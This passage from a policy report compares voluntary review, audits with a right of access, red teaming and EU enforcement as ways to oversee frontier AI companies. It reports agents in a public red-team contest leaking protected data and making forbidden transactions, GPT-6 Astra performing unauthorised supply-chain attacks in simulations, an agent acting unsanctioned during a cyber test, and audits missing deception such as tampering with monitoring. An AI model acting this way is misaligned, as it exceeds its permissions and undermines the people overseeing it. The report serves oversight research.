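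The gap was widest in risk governance, which covers audits, board oversight and who makes decisions. The median company scored 20% there, while the best practices combined would have earned 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also zero. Stelling and colleagues conclude that mechanisms for independent oversight are largely absent, and that the frameworks are better suited to a company's internal work on risk than to outsiders holding it to account. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. Some weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why.

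The researchers acknowledge that these are harsh standards for a young industry. They also scored what companies had written down, and a company may do more than it promises. If it invites a reviewer without having committed to do so, the review doesn't raise its score.

However, SB 53 exposes companies that make precise promises to more legal risk than companies that make vague ones. If a company promises that an outside team will test every new model for at least four weeks, the attorney general can prove a breach from the test dates. If it promises outside testing "as appropriate", a breach is almost impossible to prove, so a cautious lawyer would advise vagueness. Supporters of disclosure can reply that investors and prospective employees also read the frameworks, and that comparisons like this one make vagueness embarrassing. They can also use the 54% figure to show that stronger commitments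 are practical, since some competitor has already made each of them.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The 308-word document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", as quoted by Basu. Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and give oversight staff enough power to keep models from hacking into other systems. They are also to bring in outside evaluators and have an independent board committee review reports on how the controls are working.

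The accord contains no penalty. Hours before its release, Speaker Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that fall short (Gold and Talcott, 2026, *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*). But the White House announced no means of enforcement, and Trump called the agreement "morally binding". A company that ignored it would risk criticism, and perhaps the future "laws or regulations" that the text vaguely mentions.

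There has been little visible follow-up from the government. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News on 10 October reported that the administration had not yet given details of how the commitments would work.

Anthropic took the clearest step by a signatory on 15 October, when it announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, the nonprofit evaluator. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture.

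The accord probably deserves little of the credit for the access Anthropic announced, although Anthropic cited it in the announcement. Amodei had publicly promised this kind of access about two weeks before the White House meeting, and METR had been examining Anthropic's internal data since August. METR lists earlier pilot assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, but not with xAI, which signed the accord.

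### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is the best evidence that voluntary review can produce findings a company might not have published on its own. Its main result, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is speeding up the company's AI development. If agents inside a company help build their successors, oversight may matter most between an internal advance and its public release, a period that outsiders would miss if they watched only product launches.

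METR's study of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR saw scores for models that Anthropic had not released, and described its access as "unprecedented" in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). However, METR did not ask to use the unreleased models themselves, and Anthropic could decline individual requests, as Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out.

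Outsiders can follow the part of the method that compares trends. Anthropic combines its models' results on many benchmarks into one score, using its own version of an index from the research group Epoch AI. METR estimated that this score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR also drew on internal evidence that it could not publish. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Its rough guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

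A second document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), is more directly critical of the company. Anthropic's public risk report, published in August, said that AI was speeding up the company's research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. METR also read the private version, which was less confident. According to Brinsa, it put the central estimate just under two and called it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The review agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If Anthropic had not invited METR to review the report,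 readers would have had only the public wording.

METR had reviewed the company unfavourably before. In May, METR (2026) examined an earlier report, from February, in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, partly because of later evidence, but judged the report's own evidence inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer to a staff survey as a "no". METR expected the company to revise the public version in response.

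METR finds fault often enough that it probably doesn't approve everything, so its agreement that the July models posed little catastrophic risk deserves more weight than approval from a reviewer that had never objected to anything. But the acceleration finding is a weak test of how Anthropic handles bad news, because Amodei had been warning about acceleration since September, and a company about to sell shares may benefit from a report that its products are improving twice as fast.

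Readers also cannot check most of the key evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR states that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

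Midway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. The subject would probably have been awkward for a company that presents itself as putting safety first, though Anthropic may have had an innocent reason for dropping it. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

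Anthropic's own position changed around the same time. Its safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In the week of METR's report, the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment, and she concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already met the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic amended its filing with the US securities regulator to state that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

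The timing does not show that METR's finding prompted the change. Anthropic had the underlying data all along and was already close to saying the same thing. It was also writing for investors, who can sue over misleading statements in a share offering. If the risk of a lawsuit made the company more candid, the improvement was due to compulsory disclosure.

### Consent that a company can take back

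The main objection is that a company can dismiss a reviewer it invited whenever it likes. In September, before the new terms, SE Gyges (2026) wrote in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has no authority over Anthropic "that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". Gyges also calls METR understaffed and too close socially to the people it reviews. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

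A company can also keep the reviewer but narrow the task, as Anthropic did when it dropped the check on computing power. Reviewers have reason to be careful about criticising companies too. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Supporters can point out that Anthropic's terms have so far become more favourable to reviewers. METR (2026) had ten business days of access when it assessed the model Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, and it relied heavily on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, although METR signed off on the final text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) later wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that still let Anthropic veto publication, but Anthropic redacted nothing. Boero (2026) reports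 in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can no longer veto METR's conclusions under the arrangement announced in October. Anthropic can still require redactions, but METR may disclose that they exist and whether its findings depend on them.

METR's right to disclose redactions partly answers the objection. Outsiders often learn little from a company's silence because they don't know whether it has anything to hide, and METR can now tell them when it does. The public knows about the abandoned check on computing power because METR reported it. If Anthropic sent the evaluators away altogether, it would be considerably embarrassed, since Amodei has called their access "the key step for verifiability" of any promise to slow down.

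Embarrassment can penalize a company, but outsiders can't control how much, and the company can reduce it by citing trade secrets. The threat is also weakest against companies that have promised least, because a developer that never invited METR in can't be embarrassed for expelling it. Mowshowitz thought it was worth accepting the redactions to get the report at all, but also urged Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full version. A body with legal power can use a voluntary review in this way to learn what to ask for.

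Cotra offers a further defence of invited investigations in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). An auditor needs criteria, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and companies' claims on the subject are mostly too vague to verify or disprove. She therefore wants outside investigators to work more like scientists for now, publishing as much of their evidence as they can so that others can judge both the companies and the evaluators. METR's redacted report falls well short of that standard. Cotra also expects that reducing the risk durably will require shared technical standards, enforced across the industry, and she thinks invited investigations help to produce the knowledge those standards need. Companies would therefore have to keep consenting to investigations even as the findings become the basis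 for rules that bind them.

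## The case for auditors and red teams with a right of access

A legal right of access would remove the need for that consent. Its advocates worry that a company will refuse an outside examination exactly when it would uncover something serious. If they are right, voluntary reviews mostly cover the companies and subjects that need them least. The advocates want qualified auditors to be able to examine an AI company whether or not it agrees, and legal protection for people who test its products without an invitation.

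### What other industries allow their auditors

Many of these ideas appeared together in *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which compared 13 audit systems in fields such as company accounts, nursing homes, drugs and organic food. It starts from how much people with no contract have discovered about AI systems. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tested facial recognition software, but for years it did not measure whether accuracy differed between demographic groups. It began doing so after an advocacy group, the Algorithmic Justice League, published its own audit. The software turned out to misidentify Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men.

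Companies have kept much tighter control of the audits they invited. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, commissioned an audit that covered the documentation for one of its assessments but did not independently evaluate its data or models. Anyone who wanted to read the results had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers who work without a company's permission avoid such terms but risk legal trouble. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers who were studying its advertising, and Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action.

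Raji and colleagues proposed modelling AI auditing on institutions that work in other fields. Every third-party system they surveyed gives auditors some access to confidential information, and they judged the lack of such access to be the biggest weakness of AI auditing. They also wanted auditors to be accredited, under a board like the one that has supervised the auditors of American public companies since the Enron scandal. Training matters because examiners' judgments can differ widely. In one study, food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed about how to apply the health code 60% of the time, and a randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent.

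A national incident database would help auditors decide where to look. For instance, complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes did at later inspections. But people in low-income and minority neighbourhoods complain less about some problems, so an agency that relied on complaints alone would neglect those neighbourhoods. Finally, auditors would file every report, or at least a summary of it, in a register, making it harder for companies to hide bad results.

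Some of this evidence also supports unannounced inspections. Patients at 205 English hospitals reported cleaner wards during inspection periods. An AI company that knew when its auditor was coming could likewise tidy its records.

Raji and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison has limits. They selected evidence from many unrelated fields, and the features may work only in combination. For example, access may achieve little if the auditor isn't independent. Restaurants and nursing homes also change more slowly than AI agents, and inspectors have a fairly clear idea of what a safe kitchen looks like.

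### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* adapts these lessons to the companies that build the most capable models. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who now leads the nonprofit AVERI, wrote it with many co-authors. They propose that auditors use four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to state how much each audit could have missed.

| Level | Duration | What auditors can catch | What they can miss | Rough cost |
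| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests; glaring gaps in documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Careless safety work; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
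| AAL-3, high | Several years | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that are new even to experts | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, an auditor tests one system and largely takes the company's word for the rest. She might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, she reruns some of the company's own tests, compares its release decisions with its written policy, and checks that customers are using the same model she examined. At AAL-3, she can look into anything that worries her and interview anyone relevant. AAL-4 adds unannounced visits, several audit teams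 that work independently, and checks on the computing hardware. Brundage and his co-authors base this level on arms control, and suggest that the United States and China might need it to verify an agreement on AI safety.

The proposal recommends AAL-1 for leading developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. As of January 2026, it projected that AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

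The levels help readers judge how much evidence a pass provides. An AAL-1 audit will probably pass a company that is hiding a dangerous system, just as it would pass an honest one, so a pass should barely reassure a reader who suspects deception. The same pass is stronger evidence against ordinary carelessness.

AAL-3 is the first level that gives auditors authority to examine anything they choose, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at that level. METR's recent work at Anthropic already had several features of AAL-2, though Anthropic could decline requests. AAL-2 would therefore be only a modest step for the most open companies, and would mainly affect companies that now allow much less access.

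The proposal also relies more on incentives than compulsion. Governments would require audits of the AI they buy, insurers would clarify which AI risks they cover, and an "auditor of auditors" could withdraw accreditation from audit firms that do poor work. A developer with few government customers could still refuse to take part.

### Who would hold the right

In 2024, California came close to requiring audits by law. Senate Bill 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. From 2026, it would have required their developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor would have had access to unredacted material and would have reported any failure to comply with the law. The developer would have published a redacted version of the auditor's report, and the state attorney general could have asked for the full version.

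Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his veto message, he objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, regardless of whether people were using them in risky settings, and that this could give the public a false sense of security. He wrote that smaller models might prove just as dangerous. His objection concerned which companies the law should cover, and it would apply much less to a bill that required audits wherever an agent makes high-stakes decisions.

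SB 1047 would have left developers to hire their own auditors, which raises other problems. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposes a different arrangement. The government would decide what outcome it wants and license private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Every company in the industry would have to buy supervision from one of them. The private regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government would take away the licence of any that failed to achieve the outcome.

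For insurers' claims agents, the required outcome might be that tribunals overturn no more than 1% of refusals. Companies would be tempted to pick the most lenient regulator, but the government could identify lax regulators by counting the overturned refusals. Catastrophic risks are harder to handle this way because a lax regulator might supervise a dangerous developer for years without any visible failure. The government would have to inspect methods after all.

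*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines which audits a government should carry out itself. It studies nine regimes, mostly American, and divides each audit into designing it, gathering evidence and judging that evidence. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For the security of radio devices, private auditors gather and judge the evidence, and public bodies only supervise the auditors. Across the nine cases, public bodies did more of the auditing where failures could badly hurt third parties, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and companies' claims were expensive to verify.

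Advanced AI scores high on all of these, at least for tests that involve a model's inner workings. Stein and colleagues therefore want public bodies to participate directly in the most sensitive model tests. Private firms under public supervision could handle audits of governance and security, along with tests that need only ordinary access to the model. They estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the EU or the United States might need hundreds of public employees for this. Their study describes how governments have divided the work and does not measure which division works best. The pattern may partly reflect history or lobbying, though it seems sensible for a government to keep the most dangerous tests to itself.

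### What a red team can prove

Readers of an audit usually have to trust the auditor's opinion because they can't repeat her work. A red team that finds a failure can show the company how to reproduce it. One reproducible failure proves that the flaw exists, even if the finder is a student with no credentials or a rival with a grudge. Accreditation therefore matters less for red teams than for auditors, and the case for opening red teaming to many people is stronger.

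A red team's clean result proves little unless the team was skilled and thorough. A single failure doesn't show how often an agent fails in ordinary use, or whether it is worse than its competitors. An audit can support positive conclusions that a red team can't, for instance that a company followed its own release policy.

Public contests produce far more attempted attacks than a small team can make. In the spring of 2025, the security company Gray Swan and the UK government's AI Security Institute invited the public to make AI agents break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that contestants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 agents in 44 realistic scenarios, and more than 60,000 succeeded. Some agents gave out data they should have protected, and others carried out forbidden financial transactions.

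About one attempt in thirty succeeded, but that rate is a poor guide to normal use. The number of tries an attacker needs is more useful. In follow-up tests with a selection of the successful attacks, nearly all of 19 models violated most of the policies tested within 10 to 100 attempts. Larger and more capable models were not much more resistant. The models are now old, and their exact scores are weak evidence about current ones. But a contest like this can show that a weakness is industry-wide, which an audit of one company cannot.

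Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) are more sceptical in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. They reviewed the research literature and red-teaming exercises at AI companies, and found little agreement on what red-teaming was for, who should do it, or what should happen to the results. A company could say it had red-teamed a model without disclosing what the team had looked for or whether the company had fixed the problems they found. They concluded that treating red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", which reassures people without making them safer.

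Their criticism applies most clearly to teams that a company hires and whose reports it keeps private. A right of access would answer only part of it, because an outside team that could test any agent would still need a clear definition of failure, and someone would have to make the company fix the failures the team found.

### Protection for people who test without permission

Many researchers test AI agents without an invitation or official role. Companies' terms of use often forbid the behaviour that a safety test requires, so these researchers risk losing their accounts and may fear lawsuits under anti-hacking laws. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes two protections for people who do research in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly. Companies would promise not to sue them (the legal protection) and not to suspend their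 accounts for the research (the technical one).

The second promise may matter more in practice, since a company can close an account quickly and easily. To keep companies from favouring friendly researchers, Longpre and colleagues suggested that independent bodies such as universities could vet applicants, and that researchers who lose their accounts should be able to appeal. If the company alone decides who is acting in good faith, the protection still depends on its consent, which it can withdraw. A statute would give firmer protection. *Frontier AI Auditing* supports safe harbours for researchers and auditors, but proposes that auditors who ignore established good practice should lose the protection. It also warns against a liability gap, in which nobody would be responsible for damage that a careless tester caused.

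A researcher who finds a flaw needs somewhere to report it. Suppose she discovers that an insurer's claims agent can reveal other patients' medical records. The insurer can restrict what its agent sees, but the fault may lie in the underlying model, which a dozen other insurers and a hospital also use. She may not know who they are. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a standard form for describing flaws, company programmes that accept reports of other flaws as well as conventional security holes, and a shared centre that passes each report to everyone it affects. In the 2025 contest, attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, which supports the case for a shared centre.

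This would complement the incident database that Raji and colleagues wanted. People report incidents after something has gone wrong, whereas a flaw report may arrive before anybody is hurt. But a safe harbour only helps researchers with products they can already reach. It does not let them see an insurer's logs or test an agent that a developer uses only internally.

### The British government's test of Astra

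The UK's AI Security Institute shows what a well-resourced state red team can do without legal power over companies. It is a research organisation within a government department, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and it often tests models before release. In April 2026, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The network was small and weakly defended, and the institute had deliberately left a way in.

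The institute then spent five months working with the security firm SpecterOps to build a harder one, called Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute left no deliberate way in, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on the subject, reviewed the design. The institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on this network from 10 to 13 November, according to Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*.

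GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network without human help in all 12 runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. One success would have been enough to prove that GPT-6.2 Astra could compromise the network, but 12 out of 12 show that it can do so reliably, since that result would be unlikely if its true success rate on this network were below about 78%.

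It is less clear how far this applies to real networks. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the results do not describe the product the public uses. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists further limits. Nobody was defending the network, which was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended, although they had no login credentials. But the institute called its results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools or more time might reveal more ability. It was cautious about GPT-5.6 Sol's failure for the same reason.

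The test did provide an outside check on OpenAI's own rating of the models. OpenAI had already rated both Astra models' cyber abilities as "Critical", its highest level, and the institute said its results supported that rating. A model is rated "Critical" if it meets either of two conditions, one of which is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. An outside examiner adds more when it contradicts a company's good news, but the institute's agreement still gave governments and businesses more reason to act on the rating. The National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their defences.

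OpenAI published GPT-6.2 Astra's safety documentation on 17 November, four days after the test ended, and released the model at about the same time. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI had tightened the safeguards for higher-risk cybersecurity requests and vetted people who wanted broader access. The institute's findings may have influenced these measures, but OpenAI's own rating could have led to them anyway. The institute's results became public on 1 December, two weeks after the launch.

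The institute could publish its findings and advise the rest of the government, but it could not delay the release, require particular safeguards, or insist on testing the finished product. The same limit applied in an earlier case. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how the institute found, before GPT-6 Astra came out, that the model carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than two earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI was still free to release the model, and it went ahead with the release.

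Even the institute's access depends on the companies. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in October 2025 that the institute tests models in "voluntary collaboration" with developers and had tested more than 30 (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, praised the testing institute's technical ability but called for a regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and step in when it finds harm (MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group*, 2026). In August, Narayan defended the voluntary system but did not rule out legislation (eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, 2026).

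### Who has the means to test

A legal right to test a model is little use to someone who cannot afford to run it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) separates control over a test's design from control over the resources it needs, such as computing power, data, funding and access to the model. Singapore and the United Kingdom led a 2025 exercise on AI agents in which staff at Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. There is no record of Kenya running the models.

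Adan and colleagues found the same division of labour elsewhere. In all three published exercises by the international network of AI safety institutes, the institutes that led the work also ran the models. In 12 African evaluation projects, researchers who designed a test but did not control the resources behind it were at most partly independent. A provider could end their access, or they could run out of credits before a new model came out. The study relies on published records, so it may miss some of Kenya's work, and 12 projects are a small sample. Still, it shows why a list of participants is poor evidence that each one could have reached and published a different conclusion.

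By this standard, the British institute was only partly independent in November. It designed and ran Zero Energy, but OpenAI supplied the model. A British law that guaranteed access would fix that. Kenya would need computing power and steady funding as well as a law, and OpenAI has less reason to obey a law passed in a smaller market.

### Secrets, security and too few examiners

Companies object that outsiders could leak their trade secrets. Raji and colleagues reply that every audit system they surveyed has had to deal with confidential information. When NIST tests facial recognition software, for example, companies make their models available through a special interface, so NIST can measure accuracy without inspecting the software itself. The board that inspects American audit firms keeps some of the defects it finds private if the firm corrects them within 12 months, which protects secrets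 and encourages firms to fix problems. These arrangements suit tests of what a system does, but an examiner studying a model's inner workings has to see much more, which is one reason Stein and colleagues would give that work to public bodies.

Security is a more serious problem, because the examiner may hold an unreleased model with its safeguards switched off. In 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that an agent had behaved in an unsanctioned way during a routine cyber test. On 1 October, the institute described changes to its testing environment and acknowledged that work remained. It kept Zero Energy disconnected from the internet, and it simulated every action in its September test of GPT-6 Astra. AI companies had similar incidents during their own tests that year, so keeping outsiders away would not remove the danger. But each additional examiner with this access adds another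 place where something can go wrong. That favours leaving the most dangerous tests to a few well-protected institutions, and makes it harder to give more countries the means to run their own.

People who can do the work are also scarce. This looks manageable for the largest developers. Repeating METR's study of AI research at Anthropic at each of a dozen companies would take six or seven person-years. That would cover only one question at each company, but even a dozen AAL-2 audits at $1 million or somewhat more would be a small expense for firms this size. Hiring would be harder, since these companies compete for the same people. Raji and colleagues would enlarge the supply by accrediting law firms, journalists and public interest groups as well as academics. They prefer accreditation to government licensing, which tends to reduce the number of people in a profession and has not clearly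 improved quality.

Thousands of organisations use agents they did not build, too many for auditors to examine closely. An insurance regulator, for example, might send auditors to the insurers with the most complaints and to a few others chosen at random, so that an insurer whose customers rarely complain could not count on avoiding an audit. The regulator would also need a way to deal with insurers that refuse to open their files, because an auditor can withhold approval but only a regulator or a court can order an insurer to give access.

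## The case for regulators and courts that can impose costs

People who want stronger regulators and courts argue that an insurer loses nothing by refusing to open its files unless someone can penalize it. Companies readily fix problems when the fix is cheap, so a good record of cooperation, like the one from the appeal panel's first year, may only mean that nobody has yet asked for anything expensive. On this view, a finding reliably changes what a company does only when someone can compel answers and make defiance cost more than compliance.

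Penalties for false answers would also make companies' statements more informative, as in Kartik's model. Careful companies may benefit too, because a developer that spends two extra months on testing can lose customers to a rival that doesn't, and a rule that binds both removes most of that disadvantage. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, sees a "democratic deficit" in letting AI companies and industry-led standards bodies decide how much risk is acceptable.

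### Persuasion with a penalty behind it

A regulator with strong powers does not need to use them often. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite argued that regulators should try persuasion first and punish only when it fails. They drew the options as a pyramid with persuasion at the wide base, where most cases should end. The levels above it are warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of a licence and, at the tip, permanent loss of the licence. The regulator moves up when a company resists and back down when it cooperates.

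The approach suits a regulator that can't tell in advance whether a company is trying to comply or will cheat if it expects to get away with it. Punishing a company that was trying to comply makes it resentful. Starting with trust may encourage the other kind to cheat, but the regulator can then tell from the company's response which kind it is.

Severe penalties have much of their effect without being used. A company that knows it could eventually lose its licence has a reason to settle at the first meeting, so a regulator with harsher sanctions can be gentler. But a regulator whose only sanction is to close the company is in a weak position, because if closure would put thousands of people out of work, the company can guess that it won't happen. Intermediate penalties make the threat of closure believable because each step up is small enough for the regulator to take.

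By this standard, the White House accord has only the base of the pyramid. The pyramid also depends on legibility, since a regulator that can't tell whether a company has fixed a problem doesn't know whether to move up or down.

### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The European Union has the closest thing to such a pyramid for AI. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and underlie most AI agents. The rules apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission acts mainly through its AI Office. Christoph (2026) describes the powers as an escalating sequence in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

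| Step | Article | What the Commission can do | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information request | 91 | Demand documents, such as test reports and summaries of training data | To check whether a company complies |
| Evaluation | 92 | Test the model, or appoint independent experts to do so | The documents were insufficient, or a model may pose a risk across the EU |
| Corrective measures | 93 | Tell the company to comply or to reduce a risk | For risk reduction, an evaluation must first raise serious concern |
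| Market restriction | 93 | Have the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Where "necessary and appropriate" |
| Fine | 101 | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The company broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

Fines come last in the table, but the European Commission can use them to enforce every earlier step. *Article 101* allows it to fine a company for withholding documents, giving misleading answers, refusing access to a model or ignoring a requested measure, so a "request" in this law is close to an order.

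The power to evaluate gives examiners much of what advocates of audits want. The European Commission's text of *Article 92* mentions access to source code. Its procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), add the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and every level of access the company's employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would reveal what the examiners looked at. When it appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they had contracts with any AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. This protects their independence but may rule out some of the few people with relevant experience.

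The European Commission's text of *Article 93* lets the AI Office try persuasion through a "structured dialogue" with the company before requesting a measure. If the company offers to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. The company can then be fined if it breaks that commitment.

In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens the proceedings that lead to a fine. It can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence, at first sight, shows a breach. Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

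The fines are large enough to matter. Christoph estimates that 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. At that rate, a company with a turnover of €20 billion would face a fine of up to €600 million, whereas California's ceiling is $1 million per violation.

Removing a model from the market works even on a company that could never pay a large fine, so it avoids the problem that Shavell described. But this step is hard to take because European businesses that had built products on the model would lose it too. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Commission also can't use physical force against a company that defies it and would need national authorities for that.

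### The first four months

The Commission began with its mildest enforcement step, requesting information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. The questions that went to more than 30 companies were about copyright, and the recipients were developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal enquiries. Headlines such as Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) nonetheless linked the requests to that summer's safety incidents.

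The European Commission sent safety questions only to some developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how companies protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. A company that doesn't answer can expect a second request and then a fine.

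In September, a European Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall in connection with actual incidents before. In November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their incidents.

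Starting with requests is roughly what Ayres and Braithwaite would do, provided the Commission is willing to go further. In November, the policy groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, where necessary, removal from the market and fines. In their open letter, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they also object that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

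The complaint is fair, because the Act doesn't make companies get approval before they release a model. Most large developers show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which lets them choose safety measures they consider "appropriate" and asks them to justify the choice. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, with Meta the most prominent company to refuse. Christoph notes that companies outside the Code can expect more requests for information. Self-declaration is less of a weakness when the regulator can inspect the model and fine companies that mislead regulators, but only if companies believe that an inspection will happen.

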